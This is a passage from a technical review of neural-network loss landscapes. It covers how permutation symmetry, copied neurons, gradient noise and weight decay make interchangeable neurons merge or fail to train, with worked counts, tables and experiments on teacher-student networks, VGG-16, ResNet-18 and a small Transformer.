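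At a permutation point, one of the two equal neurons is redundant. A student of width 5 already has a redundant neuron at zero loss, so it can reorder its neurons without crossing a barrier.

Suppose the fifth neuron is silent, meaning that its outgoing weight is zero. Its incoming weights can change freely until they match those of neuron 1. Outgoing weight can then move from neuron 1 to its copy until neuron 1 is silent. The loss stays at zero throughout, and neuron 1 can then take the place of another neuron. Repeating these moves produces every ordering of the neurons. Şimşek and colleagues prove that one extra neuron joins the separate minima into one connected set in this way, as long as the minimal network is unique up to reordering. In deeper networks, each hidden layer needs one extra neuron.

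They also prove that this set contains every zero-loss point if the data cover the whole input space and the activation function has no further symmetries. A sum of softplus and sigmoid meets the second condition. When they trained 50 students of width 10 with this activation to imitate a teacher of width 4, all 50 reached zero loss. Each of the 500 hidden neurons was either a copy of a teacher neuron or part of a group that contributed nothing to the output. For example, 34 neurons contributed nothing individually, and 54 belonged to pairs that cancelled because they had equal incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights.

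Copied neurons are thus a normal result of successful training when a student has more neurons than its teacher. The copies usually have different outgoing weights. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) shows a student of width 3 in which two neurons split a teacher neuron's outgoing weight of 10 into 6.62 and 3.38.

### Counting the copies

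Suppose a network of width r has a stationary point at which all r neurons differ. To reproduce it in a network of width m, assign one of the r neurons to each of the m positions, using every neuron at least once, and let the copies of each neuron share its outgoing weight. Each assignment gives a flat set of stationary points, because the shares can vary. The number of assignments is

G(r, m) = rᵐ − C(r, 1)·(r − 1)ᵐ + C(r, 2)·(r − 2)ᵐ − …

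where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons from r. The first term counts all assignments, the second subtracts those that leave out a neuron, and the later terms correct for double subtraction. For a student of width 5:

- G(3, 5) = 3⁵ − 3·2⁵ + 3·1⁵ = 243 − 96 + 3 = 150
- G(2, 5) = 2⁵ − 2·1⁵ = 32 − 2 = 30
- G(1, 5) = 1

The first result is easy to check directly. Either one neuron appears three times, which gives 3 × 20 = 60 arrangements, or two neurons appear twice each, which gives 3 × 30 = 90.

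T(r*, m) is the number of flat pieces that make up the zero-loss set of a student of width m when r* is the smallest width that can reach zero loss. With a teacher of width 4 and a student of width 5, the student can contain two copies of one teacher neuron, which gives G(4, 5) = 1,024 − 972 + 192 − 4 = 240 pieces, or it can have one silent neuron with arbitrary incoming weights, which gives 5! = 120 pieces. So T(4, 5) = 240 + 120 = 360. G leaves out pieces of the second kind because a point with such a neuron is generally not stationary when the loss is above zero.

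In wider students, several neurons can also form groups whose outgoing weights cancel. The general formula is

T(r*, m) = G(r*, m) + Σᵤ C(m, u)·G(r*, m − u)·g(u)

where u runs from 1 to m − r* and g(u) is the number of ways to divide u neurons into groups.

At width 45, G(3, 45) is about 3⁴⁵ and G(4, 45) is about 4⁴⁵. Since T(4, 45) is larger than G(4, 45), the ratio G(3, 45)/T(4, 45) is at most about (3/4)⁴⁵, or 2.4 in a million. The true ratio is below 10⁻²³, because nearly all the pieces contain groups that cancel.

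### The two limits

Şimşek and colleagues derive what happens to these counts in two limits. In the first, the student has a fixed number h of spare neurons, and the teacher becomes very wide. For stationary points of networks with k neurons fewer than the teacher, the ratio G(r* − k, m)/T(r*, m) approaches

(r*)ᵏ / [2ᵏ · (h + 1)(h + 2)…(h + k)]

With one spare neuron and k = 1, this ratio is r*/4, so as r* grows, the copied stationary points eventually outnumber the zero-loss pieces by any factor.

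In the second limit, the teacher's width stays fixed and the student becomes very wide. The total number of copied sets divided by T is then at most ((r* − 1)/r*)ᵐ, which approaches zero.

G is the number of copies of a single stationary point, so finding the total also requires the number of distinct stationary points at each narrower width. The second result relies on the assumption that a network with k neurons fewer than the teacher has at most C(r* − 1, k − 1) distinct stationary points, not counting reorderings. This assumption makes the sum convenient, but the task doesn't guarantee it. For a teacher of width 4, the limits are one point at width 3, three at width 2 and three at width 1. The total at student width 5 is then at most 150 + 3·30 + 3·1 = 243 = 3⁵.

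This hardly matters at width 45. Even with the loose bound of 2.4 in a million, a three-neuron network would need more than 400,000 distinct stationary points for their copies to outnumber the zero-loss pieces. At width 5, however, three distinct stationary points of the three-neuron network would give 450 copied sets, more than the 360 zero-loss pieces.

### Do the counts explain the failures?

The experiment at width 5 is not an example of the first limit. If there is one stationary point at each narrower width, there are 150 + 30 + 1 = 181 copied sets, about half the number of zero-loss pieces (360). Under the same assumption, with one spare neuron, the copied sets first outnumber T when the teacher has six neurons. Students already fail when the teacher has four neurons, where the trend described by the formula for wide teachers does not yet dominate.

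The counts also leave out some stationary points, because they include copies only from networks narrower than the teacher. A stationary point of a four-neuron network with positive loss would add another 240 sets at width 5. The 360 pieces do not include every zero-loss solution either. Sigmoid neurons obey σ(z) = 1 − σ(−z), so a student can reverse the signs of all the weights of one teacher neuron and use its own fifth neuron to supply the missing constant.

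Even with a complete count, we would know little about training, because all of these sets have zero volume in the full parameter space. The important quantity is the share of random starts that lead to each set, which depends on the surrounding landscape. Gradient descent with small steps almost never converges to a strict saddle from a random start, so a single local minimum with a large basin can stop more runs than a very large number of strict saddles.

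Saddles can still slow training down. When Şimşek and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST digits, the gradient in narrow networks shrank and then grew again, as it would near a saddle. These dips were shorter in wider networks. But we can't tell from a small gradient whether the nearby saddle has copied neurons. Slowing down near a saddle is also different from failing to train, and the failed width-5 run that they plot ended at a local minimum.

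The deeper experiment does not support the counting argument either. For deep networks, the counts for the individual layers multiply. If each hidden layer has five neurons in the student and three in the narrower network, the ratio is (150/360)³, or about 0.07. This ratio would suggest that depth helps, but deep students slightly wider than their teacher typically failed. The calculation also omits networks that lose a neuron in only one or two layers. Adding those, with one stationary point for each set of widths, brings the ratio to about 0.98, so whether the argument predicts that depth helps or hurts depends on which networks one counts.

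Sareen and colleagues measure volume instead, by estimating the probability that random starting weights fall within a distance ε of a global minimum. For networks with one input and one output, they derive a lower bound on how much this probability grows when the student gains a neuron. The bound guarantees growth once the squared width times the total size of the teacher's outgoing weights exceeds roughly ε^(−1/4). This probability is more relevant to training than a count, but most successful runs start far from any minimum. Sareen and colleagues describe their analysis as an existence result that does not determine where gradient descent converges. In their experiments, wider students converged in fewer steps.

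### Failures without copied neurons

Safran and Shamir (2017) measured the effect of width directly in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. Their networks sum the outputs of ReLU neurons, with every outgoing weight fixed at 1. The teacher's incoming weight vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The inputs follow a normal distribution, which gives the average loss an exact formula, so gradient descent can run without sampling data. They ran it from 1,000 random starts for each combination of student and teacher widths up to 20. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a local minimum with positive loss.

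| Teacher width | Student of equal width | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 13 | 73% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% | 0% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not tested |

One extra neuron prevents many failures, and two prevented all of them at these sizes, although from the counts alone we might expect failures with large teachers. With a teacher of width 18 and a student of width 20, the zero-loss set has G(18, 20) pieces, one for each way to assign the student's neurons to the teacher's. A single stationary point of a 17-neuron network has about 2.6 times that many copies, yet none of the 1,000 runs failed.

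The runs that failed with one extra neuron ended at points where no student neuron copies another. Safran and Shamir verified that the curvature at these points is positive in every direction, which rules out copies. If two of the student's ReLU neurons pointed the same way, one could grow longer and the other shorter without changing the output, so the curvature in that direction would be zero. In the smallest example, with a teacher of width 8 and a student of width 9, seven student neurons nearly match seven teacher neurons. The other two point in different directions and together fail to reproduce the eighth teacher neuron.

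Copying a neuron can even make it possible to escape such minima. In *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) prove for the same kind of teacher that splitting a neuron at a non-global minimum turns the minimum into a saddle. The proof assumes a condition on the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, which they checked numerically. The earlier result that such splits preserve a minimum doesn't apply because the inputs here cover the whole space, so turning the copies away from each other changes the output for some inputs.

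This plausibly explains why a little extra width helps so much in these networks. A trap for the narrower student becomes a saddle for the wider one, so the wider student fails only if it gets stuck in a new trap. The argument does not prove that new traps are rare, and the 49.1% failure rate at width 20 shows that they can be common.

### Are the copied points all strict saddles?

Şimşek and colleagues left open whether every stationary point they count, including copies of the narrower network's minima, is a strict saddle. For networks in general, not every such point is a strict saddle.

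The classification by Ding and colleagues shows that some copied points in smooth networks with one output are local minima. Their theorems concern one neuron at a time, but they can be applied repeatedly to cover points with several copied neurons. This works because splitting one neuron leaves the network's errors unchanged, so the inner Hessians of the other neurons also stay the same.

Martinelli and colleagues found that training small networks without biases can end at such minima. The width-5 students also had one output and a smooth activation function, so copied minima could have caused some of their failures. In the deeper experiment, copied minima are a less likely cause in the first two hidden layers, where each neuron feeds several others.

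Greater width does not always remove copied minima. In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) construct a teacher with two inputs and three ReLU neurons whose incoming weights point at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. They prove that every student with three or more neurons has a local minimum with positive loss. The minimum at width 3 has three distinct neurons, and they obtain the minima at larger widths by splitting one of those neurons into copies. The inputs follow a normal distribution, as in the experiments with perpendicular teachers, but this teacher's neurons are not perpendicular. The proof does not establish how often training reaches these minima.

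Zimmermann and colleagues add a trainable linear connection from the input directly to the output of both the teacher and the student. With this connection, if the teacher's incoming weight vectors lie in a plane and its outgoing weights are positive, a student at least as wide as the teacher has no local minimum with positive loss, as long as the student's outgoing weights are not negative.

They also prove that, without the linear connection, a wide student with two inputs has many redundant neurons at any stationary point. If all its outgoing weights are positive, its neurons point in at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has neurons. For example, a student with 1,000 neurons and a teacher with three has at most six distinct directions at such a point, whether or not the loss there is zero.

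## Image classifiers trained with noisy gradients

Gradient noise can make two neurons converge at a strict saddle, even where full-batch gradient descent would drive them apart. Noise usually helps a system leave an unstable point, but here its effect on the difference between the neurons shrinks as they become alike, because equal neurons always receive equal gradients and the gradients of nearly equal neurons differ only in proportion to that difference.

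### When noise makes a saddle attractive

Let s be the difference between two nearly equal neurons along one direction. A step of SGD multiplies s by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the current batch's loss along that direction. This curvature varies between batches and can be positive on many of them even if its average over the data is negative.

Suppose h is 1 or −1.2 with equal probability. The mean is −0.1, so full-batch gradient descent multiplies s by 1 + 0.1η every step and escapes. SGD multiplies s by 1 − η on about half the steps and by 1 + 1.2η on the others. The table shows how much s changes over 100 steps, with 50 of each kind for SGD.

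| Learning rate η | The two SGD factors | Their product | Change in s, SGD | Change in s, full batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 and 1.12 | 1.008 | × 1.5 | × 2.7 |
| 1/6 | 0.83 and 1.2 | 1 | × 1 | × 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.6 | 0.8 | × 0.000014 | × 130 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 and 2.8 | −1.4 | × 20 million | × 1.2 million |

The product of the two factors is (1 − η)(1 + 1.2η) = 1 + 0.2η − 1.2η². The 0.2η term comes from the negative average curvature, and the −1.2η² term comes from the swings around that average. The second term outweighs the first when η exceeds 1/6, so s shrinks. At η = 0.5, halving s and then increasing it by 60% leaves 80% of the original, although the two changes average to a 5% gain. When η exceeds about 1.38, the product falls below −1 and s grows again in magnitude because the steps overshoot.

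Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021) analysed this family of examples in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*. They point out that the escape at very large learning rates does not help training, since it would happen at a minimum too. SGD also escapes at small learning rates, but slowly. In the example, the best learning rate below 1 is 1/12, where s typically grows by only 0.42% per step.

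The average of s over many runs is a poor indicator of whether SGD escapes. At η = 0.5, the average grows by 5% per step and reaches 130 times its starting value after 100 steps. But s is above its starting value in only about 3% of runs after 100 steps, and in fewer than one in a billion after 1,000 steps. A few runs with unusually many growth steps account for the entire increase in the average.

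Taking logarithms avoids this problem by turning the product of many factors into a sum. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that s converges to zero in probability if and only if

mean of log|1 − ηh| < 0

This mean is called the Lyapunov exponent. For small learning rates, expanding the logarithm gives an approximate condition:

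η > −2 · (mean of h) / (mean of h²)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.2/1.22, or 0.164, close to the exact value of 1/6. Larger batches raise the threshold by averaging out some of the swings in h. With two examples per batch instead of one, the threshold rises to about 0.33. Weight decay, which adds a constant to every h, also causes merging.

These results are consistent with earlier proofs that SGD escapes strict saddles, because those proofs assume either noise that stays strong at the saddle or a learning rate that falls to zero during training. Ziyin and colleagues call a saddle Type-I if the noise persists there and Type-II if it vanishes. They trained a ReLU network from both kinds of saddle. Every run from the Type-I saddle began to leave it immediately. Runs that started near a Type-II saddle, where two interchangeable neurons were equal, took much longer to begin leaving.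 The neurons did eventually separate, so the Type-II saddle only delayed SGD in this experiment.

### The continuous version

Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a continuous model of SGD, in which the weights drift down the full gradient while random noise shakes them. The variance of the noise depends on the weights and is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Let D(s) be half this variance per unit of time. In one dimension, if D″(0) is positive, the point s = 0 attracts training when

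L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

and does not when the sum is negative. L″(0) is the curvature of the loss, and D″(0) measures how quickly the noise grows with distance from the point. For the example above, this condition gives a threshold of η = 0.165. The upper limit at 1.38 does not appear in the continuous model because it arises from finite steps.

Their illustration is a loss with two valleys, L(θ) = ¼(θ² − μ)². Its minima are at √μ and −√μ, with a local maximum at zero between them. The weight θ follows the equation

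dθ = (μθ − θ³)dt + ζθ dB

where ζ sets the noise level and dB is a random increment with mean zero and variance dt. Close to zero, log|θ| drifts at the rate μ − ζ²/2. The first term is the push away from the maximum, and the second has the same origin as the shrinkage in the example with two factors. The weight therefore collapses to zero if ζ is larger than √(2μ).

Chen and colleagues simulated this equation with μ = 1.5, which puts the minima at ±1.22 and the threshold at ζ = 1.73. At ζ = 0.1 the runs settled around the minima. At ζ = 1 they spread out, and the most likely positions were at ±0.71, closer to the maximum. At ζ = 2.5 they collapsed to zero, where the loss is 0.56, compared with 0 at the minima. In a finer sweep with 10,000 runs at each noise level, the share of runs that ended within 10⁻¹⁵ of zero jumped at the predicted threshold.

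### From one direction to a whole neuron

Two neurons can differ in as many directions as a neuron has weights, so the direction of the noise matters as well as its strength. Noise along the line joining the two neurons tends to bring them closer together, as in the one-dimensional examples. Noise at right angles to that line moves them further apart, just as a sideways step takes a walker further from a post straight ahead.

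For many dimensions, Chen and colleagues prove that a subspace is attractive if an inequality combining these effects with the curvature holds in every direction leading out of it. A subspace that fails this condition may still attract training. In *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, Ramachandran and Sra (2026) apply a closely related condition to noise that is equally strong in all directions leading out of the subspace. Their condition then allows noise alone to trap the neurons only if there is a single such direction. With two or more, it also requires the loss or weight decay to pull the neurons toward the subspace.

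Real gradient noise is much stronger in some directions than in others, so this calculation does not rule out collapse through noise in a large network. It does show that the one-dimensional threshold may not apply to a neuron with hundreds of weights. The sign of the largest Lyapunov exponent still determines whether small differences shrink, but there is generally no formula for that exponent.

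For nonlinear networks, Chen and colleagues derive a collapse threshold in only one case, a single neuron with one input, f(x) = aσ(wx), where σ(0) = 0. Training adds fresh noise of standard deviation ζ to the labels y at every step. Both weights are attracted to zero if

½ηζ²|σ′(0)| > |Σxy| / Σx²

The right-hand side is the steepness of the best-fitting line through the origin, so it measures the strength of the pattern in the data. Simulations with 1,000 noise realisations per noise level showed a sudden change at the predicted threshold. The theorem is about a neuron that vanishes, because this network has no second neuron for it to become equal to.

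Ziyin and colleagues observed the same kind of collapse with finite steps. They trained one neuron on 100 noisy points. The loss had two local minima and a saddle where both weights were zero. At higher learning rates, SGD left whichever minimum it started in and moved to the saddle, and at still higher rates it diverged.

The evidence that two neurons become equal comes from a simulation in which Chen and colleagues trained a two-neuron network with noisy labels. The neurons' weights became identical. Raising the learning rate or the noise level made them merge faster, up to a threshold beyond which merging weakened or stopped. The one-dimensional example has the same pattern, with collapse only between 1/6 and 1.38.

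### Duplicate filters in VGG-16 and ResNet-18

In the larger experiments, Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16, a plain stack of layers, on CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-18, which has skip connections, on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. Both are standard convolutional image classifiers, so their interchangeable neurons are filters. The researchers replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape, because ReLU's scaling symmetry makes copies harder to identify.

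For each pair of neurons in a layer, they calculated the distance

dist(i, j) = 2‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² / (‖uᵢ‖² + ‖uⱼ‖²)

where uᵢ lists all the weights of neuron i. The distance is 0 for exact copies and 2 for perpendicular vectors. Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so unrelated neurons should be at a distance of about 2.

In some layers, the distances did stay around 2 throughout training. In others, a second peak formed near 0 as large groups of neurons became nearly identical. These results come from VGG-16 after 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and ResNet-18 after a million steps at 0.02. When Chen and colleagues sorted the neurons by their incoming weights alone, the outgoing weights fell into the same groups.

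Because the outgoing weights match as well, these filters really do lie close to equal-neuron subspaces and are not in channels to infinity.

To count the distinct neurons in a layer, Chen and colleagues first removed vanishing neurons, whose incoming and outgoing weights were below 10% of the largest norm in the layer. They then treated neurons as identical if their weights differed by less than 10%. The fraction of independent neurons is the share that remains after this grouping.

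Chen and colleagues describe the 10% criterion in two ways that are not equivalent. A value of 0.1 in the distance formula allows two weight vectors of equal length to differ by 32% of that length, or an angle of about 18 degrees. The other description, a difference of 10% of the length, allows an angle of about 6 degrees. Random vectors with this many entries would almost never meet either criterion, but the looser one could count neurons as identical when their responses still differ noticeably.

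Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons after 100,000 steps. In VGG-16, the fraction of independent neurons fell sharply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of filters doubles from 256 to 512. Chen and colleagues suggest that merging removes this excess capacity. In ResNet-18, the fraction rose and fell from layer to layer. They attribute this to the skip connections, because two channels joined to an earlier layer stay equal only if the matching channels in that layer are also equal.

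### How much of the merging comes from noise?

Changing the batch size alters the noise without changing the learning rate, so it directly tests whether noise strength explains neuron collapse. If it does, smaller batches should have the same effect as a higher learning rate. But when Chen and colleagues varied the batch size at a fixed learning rate of 0.02, the fraction of independent neurons changed irregularly. They suspect this is due to sampling without replacement combined with random data augmentation. Until someone confirms this, the result counts against a simple explanation based on noise strength.

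Weight decay could also explain the effect of the learning rate. All the classifier runs used weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9, and the momentum makes steps effectively about ten times larger. Under the usual convention, weight decay alone would shrink a difference along a flat direction of the loss over 100,000 steps by a factor of e⁵, or about 150, at a learning rate of 0.01, and by e⁵⁰ at a learning rate of 0.1. Higher learning rates could therefore merge more neurons even without noise.

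Runs with random labels are better evidence for the effect of noise because the learning rate and weight decay stayed fixed. Chen and colleagues gave a share of the examples in each batch a random incorrect label and trained for a million steps. Fewer independent neurons remained as this share increased. However, random labels also weaken the pattern the network can learn, so distinct neurons become less useful. In the condition on η, random labels can both increase the mean of h² and bring the mean of h closer to zero.

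Evidence from outside image classification suggests that noise can cause collapse without weight decay. Ziyin trained a model that learns a matrix as the product of two others. With a high learning rate or strong noise, SGD converged to saddles where the learned matrix had low rank. Removing the model's symmetry prevented this. That symmetry is a rotation, though, and a low-rank matrix need not contain equal neurons.

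Ziyin and colleagues found a similar loss of rank in a fully connected tanh network with 200 inputs, 200 hidden neurons and 200 outputs. They predicted fairly well where the loss of rank began, using an estimate that treats each direction separately. They also trained ResNet-18 without momentum and counted the weights that fell to nearly zero under different learning rates and amounts of label noise. Neither experiment measured whether neurons became copies of one another.

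It is also unclear whether the duplicate filters in the classifiers are at saddles or minima, since Chen and colleagues did not measure the curvature in the directions that separate them. One test would be to lower the learning rate and keep training. The filters should eventually separate if only noise holds them together, and stay together if they are at a minimum. Ziyin notes that the Hessians of trained networks often have many small negative eigenvalues, which hints that training converges to saddles, but those eigenvalues need not belong to directions that separate equal neurons.

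### Why merging might help on new data

Chen and colleagues argue that collapse removes weak patterns in the training data, which are more likely to be accidental, and keeps strong ones. They derive this for a two-layer linear student that learns from a linear teacher with noisy outputs. Any linear map breaks down into independent modes, each linking one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. Strong modes in the training data mostly come from the teacher, while many weak ones come from the noise.

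Let p be the strength of a mode in the data and q its strength in the student. Under their assumptions, √q follows the same equation as the weight in the two-valley example, with p in place of μ and ηζ² in place of ζ². The student therefore never learns a mode if

p < ηζ²/2

where ζ is the level of the gradient noise. A high learning rate raises this threshold and so excludes more modes.

This gives a reason to keep the learning rate high after the loss has levelled off. Suppose ηζ² is 0.4 and a mode has p = 0.1, half the threshold. The logarithm of q falls by 0.2 per unit of time, so after 100 units q has shrunk by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. If the learning rate now drops to a tenth, the mode is above the new threshold and q starts to grow, but its logarithm rises by only 0.16 per unit, so q needs 125 units to return to its original size. Each unit also takes ten times as many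 steps, so the recovery takes 12.5 times as many steps as the first phase, and the student never learns the mode if training stops before then.

In simulations with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, student networks trained with more gradient noise made smaller errors on new data after the learning rate dropped. Smaller batches had the same effect as noisy labels.

To look for this mechanism in the classifiers, Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18 at a learning rate of 0.1, then lowered it to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps. The later the drop in learning rate, the higher the final test accuracy and the fewer independent neurons the network had at the time of the drop. The results are averages over eight runs.

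The timing fits the argument but does not show that merging caused the improvement. A longer phase at a high learning rate also gives weight decay more time to act and changes the weights in other ways. A more direct test would keep the long phase but prevent the neurons from merging.

The theory also applies less directly to the classifiers than the shared terminology suggests. It assumes the inputs are uncorrelated and that the gradient noise and the student's starting weights line up with the modes in the data. Each mode then behaves like a one-dimensional problem, which avoids the difficulty with noise in several directions. The modes also vanish rather than become equal.

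The filter also does not distinguish a weak but real pattern from an accidental one of the same strength, so whether collapse helps depends on the data. Ziyin and colleagues found that, under strong label noise, ResNet-18 reached its best test accuracy near the boundary where collapse begins.

### Adam and Transformers

Most large models are trained with Adam or AdamW rather than plain SGD. Ramachandran and Sra derive a condition under which these optimisers trap two nearly equal units, assuming the running averages that scale the steps change slowly. They measured this condition on a small Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, trained with AdamW on modular arithmetic. The pairs of units came from its fully connected feed-forward part.

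The condition held at 50% to 62% of the checkpoints, and the average movement was towards equality at 63% to 74% of them. The optimiser pulled paired neurons together for much of the training, with frequent interruptions. Because AdamW includes weight decay, these measurements do not show how much of the pull came from noise.

Ramachandran and Sra also argue that merging happens in discrete steps, with whole groups joining at once when a network has nested symmetries. They compared a flat layer of 32 units with a binary tree built from the same units, training both with SGD and weight decay. The tree's units merged into a single cluster in 47% of runs, while the flat layer's units joined one at a time and ended in two clusters.

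For larger networks, they tracked the effective rank of the weight matrices instead of distances between neurons. Effective rank falls when neurons merge, but it also falls when many different neurons are mixtures of a few patterns. These results therefore do not show whether the larger networks also formed duplicate filters.

### Noise along a line of equal loss

Noise can also move the weights along a set of minima that all have the same loss. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, studied a two-layer linear network with skip connections that learns to output its own input from noisy labels. Infinitely many pairs of weight matrices do this equally well. After reaching one such pair, SGD drifted towards pairs where the expected squared length of the batch gradient was smallest. To predict where SGD would settle, the researchers added η/4 times that quantity to the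 loss.

The same calculation suggests how noise affects a neuron split into two copies with shares λ and 1 − λ. Only the gradients for the incoming weights depend on the shares, and the expected squared length of the batch gradient contains the factor λ² + (1 − λ)², which is smallest when the shares are equal (λ = ½).

Noise should thus slowly even out the copies' shares along a stretch of minima and bring the copies into the equal-neuron subspace. This prediction still needs to be tested experimentally. Without noise, gradient flow can stop at unequal shares, as Martinelli and colleagues found.

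### ReLU neurons that rarely disagree

For ReLU neurons, the test based on h can fail because the average loss may have negative curvature that appears in almost no individual batch. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this in a network of two ReLU neurons with two inputs and no biases. The first task rewards neurons that point in the same direction, so training steadily reduces the angle δ between them. The second rewards neurons that point in opposite directions.

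Each ReLU neuron is active on half of the inputs, and a fraction δ/π of the inputs activates exactly one of two neurons at angle δ. In this network, only those inputs push the two neurons apart on the second task. On all other inputs, both neurons receive the same linear update, and weight decay shrinks the remaining difference.

If no disagreeing input arrives soon, the angle δ shrinks and such an input becomes even less likely. The expected number of disagreeing inputs in all future batches is about bδ/(πκη), where b is the batch size and κ is the rate at which weight decay shrinks the weights. With b = 16, κ = 0.05, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001 radians, this number is about one.

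The table shows how many of 64 networks separated their neurons within 200 units of time on the second task, after different amounts of SGD training on the first.

| Time on the first task | SGD, batches of 16 | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64 | 64 |
| 200 | 59 | 64 |
| 300 | 20 | 64 |
| 400 | 7 | 64 |

After 400 units on the first task, 57 of the networks received no disagreeing input during the second task, and none of those 57 recovered. With a starting angle of 0.0001 radians and a learning rate of 0.01, raising the batch size from 1 to 64 increased the share of recovered networks from 8% to 94%.

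As in the smooth case, small batches and high learning rates favour merged neurons, but for a different reason. Based on the average curvature over individual examples at the point where the neurons are aligned, SGD should stay there at any small learning rate. Based on the curvature of the average loss, it should escape. These two curvatures would be the same for a smooth network. Whether SGD actually stays or escapes depends on how close to aligned the neurons were when the task changed.

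When Zhao and colleagues turned off weight decay during the second task, the angle shrank only weakly, and networks continued to recover for as long as they ran them. Sampling small batches makes the separating inputs rare, but weight decay is the main reason the gap between the neurons closes.

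## Weight decay and the merging of neurons

Weight decay can make two neurons equal even without gradient noise. Replacing both neurons with their average always lowers the penalty, so they merge unless averaging raises the loss on the data by more than it lowers the penalty.

Write θa for all the weights of one neuron, incoming and outgoing, and θb for those of the other. With a penalty of γ times the squared length of the parameter vector, the two neurons cost γ(|θa|² + |θb|²). If both change to (θa + θb)/2, this cost falls by

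γ(|θa|² + |θb|² − 2|(θa + θb)/2|²) = γ|θa − θb|²/2

For example, weights of 1 and 2 have squares that add up to 5, while two weights of 1.5 give 4.5. If averaging raises the data loss by Δ, the averaged pair has the lower total loss when

γ > 2Δ / |θa − θb|²

The penalty falls in this way for any two lists of weights, whether or not the neurons are interchangeable. Permutation symmetry matters when the neurons are already close, because it makes the slope of the loss zero in the difference directions at the equal point. Δ therefore shrinks in proportion to the square of the gap, and the threshold on the right-hand side approaches a finite number, half the size of the negative curvature. Without the symmetry, Δ would generally shrink only in proportion to the gap, so the threshold would grow without limit as the neurons approached each other, and they would never become exactly equal.

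### The mirror theorem

Ziyin proves a theorem for every symmetry that acts like a reflection and applies it to neurons as a special case. A loss has a mirror symmetry if replacing the parameter vector θ with (I − 2P)θ doesn't change the loss. The projection matrix P extracts the component of θ along certain directions, so I − 2P reverses that component and leaves the rest unchanged. The mirror is the set of points where that component is zero.

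Swapping two neurons fits this definition. Let P map (θa, θb) to ((θa − θb)/2, (θb − θa)/2). Subtracting twice this result from (θa, θb) gives (θb, θa). The mirror is the set where θa = θb, and projecting a point onto it replaces both neurons with their average.

The theorem has four parts:

1. On the mirror, the gradient has no component leading off it, whatever the value of γ.
2. On the mirror, the Hessian splits into one block for directions along the mirror and another for directions across it.
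3. For every point off the mirror, there is a value of γ above which the point's projection onto the mirror has a lower total loss.
4. There is a value of γ above which every minimum lies on the mirror.

The statements about the gradient and the Hessian generalize the properties of equal-neuron subspaces described earlier, and they hold without weight decay. For two neurons, the statement about projections is the averaging inequality. Ziyin gives this as a separate result for permutations, which also covers convolutional filters and any other interchangeable groups of parameters. Other mirrors lead to other simple states. For example, under the sign flip of a tanh neuron, the projection sets all the neuron's weights to zero.

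The guarantee about all minima is the strongest part, but it applies only in extreme cases. Its proof assumes that the curvature of the data loss never falls below some constant −c. If 2γ is larger than c, the total loss curves upwards everywhere and has only one minimum. Swapping two neurons turns a minimum into another minimum, so the two neurons must be equal at the only minimum. The same reasoning applies to every symmetry of the network, so all the neurons in each layer must be equal, and the layer acts as a single neuron. Tanh neurons also have a sign-flip symmetry, so their weights must be zero and the layer has no effect.

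The curvature assumption can also fail. In the two-weight example, the curvature across the diagonal is 2 − w², which has no lower bound. Ziyin notes that the assumption does hold for smooth losses within any bounded region.

### Two weights that merge at a small penalty

Adding weight decay to the two-weight example gives

L = ½[(w₁ + w₂ − 3)² + (w₁w₂ − 2)²] + γ(w₁² + w₂²)

Without weight decay, the minima are (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the stationary point with equal weights is a saddle. With weight decay, setting both slopes to zero shows that two different weights can be at a stationary point only if their sum is 3/(1 + 2γ) and their product is 2 + 2γ. Two real numbers with a given sum and product can differ only if the square of the sum exceeds four times the product. As γ grows, the sum falls and the product rises, so this condition fails once γ reaches about 0.0241.

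| γ | Weights at the minimum | Curvature across the diagonal at the equal point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 and 2.000 | −0.080 |
| 0.01 | 1.093 and 1.848 | −0.047 |
| 0.02 | 1.242 and 1.643 | −0.014 |
| 0.03 | 1.428 and 1.428 | +0.020 |

Above the threshold, the equal pair is the only stationary point, so it is the global minimum, and gradient descent with small steps reaches it from any starting point.

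Weight decay adds 2γ to the curvature across the diagonal. It also shrinks the equal weights, which makes 2 − w² less negative. If the weights stayed at 1.442, the threshold would be 0.040. Ziyin's discussion of training dynamics adds γ to each curvature, but the second derivative of γw² is 2γ. Using γ would put the threshold at 0.034. The factor of 2 also matters in practice because many software libraries define weight decay as the multiple of each weight added to its gradient, which is 2γ in this notation.

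Applying the averaging inequality to the original minimum gives a much higher value of γ. Moving from (1, 2) to (1.5, 1.5) raises the data loss by 0.03125, so averaging these weights lowers the total loss only when γ exceeds 0.0625. The inequality compares two fixed pairs of weights, whereas the minimum itself moves towards the diagonal as γ increases.

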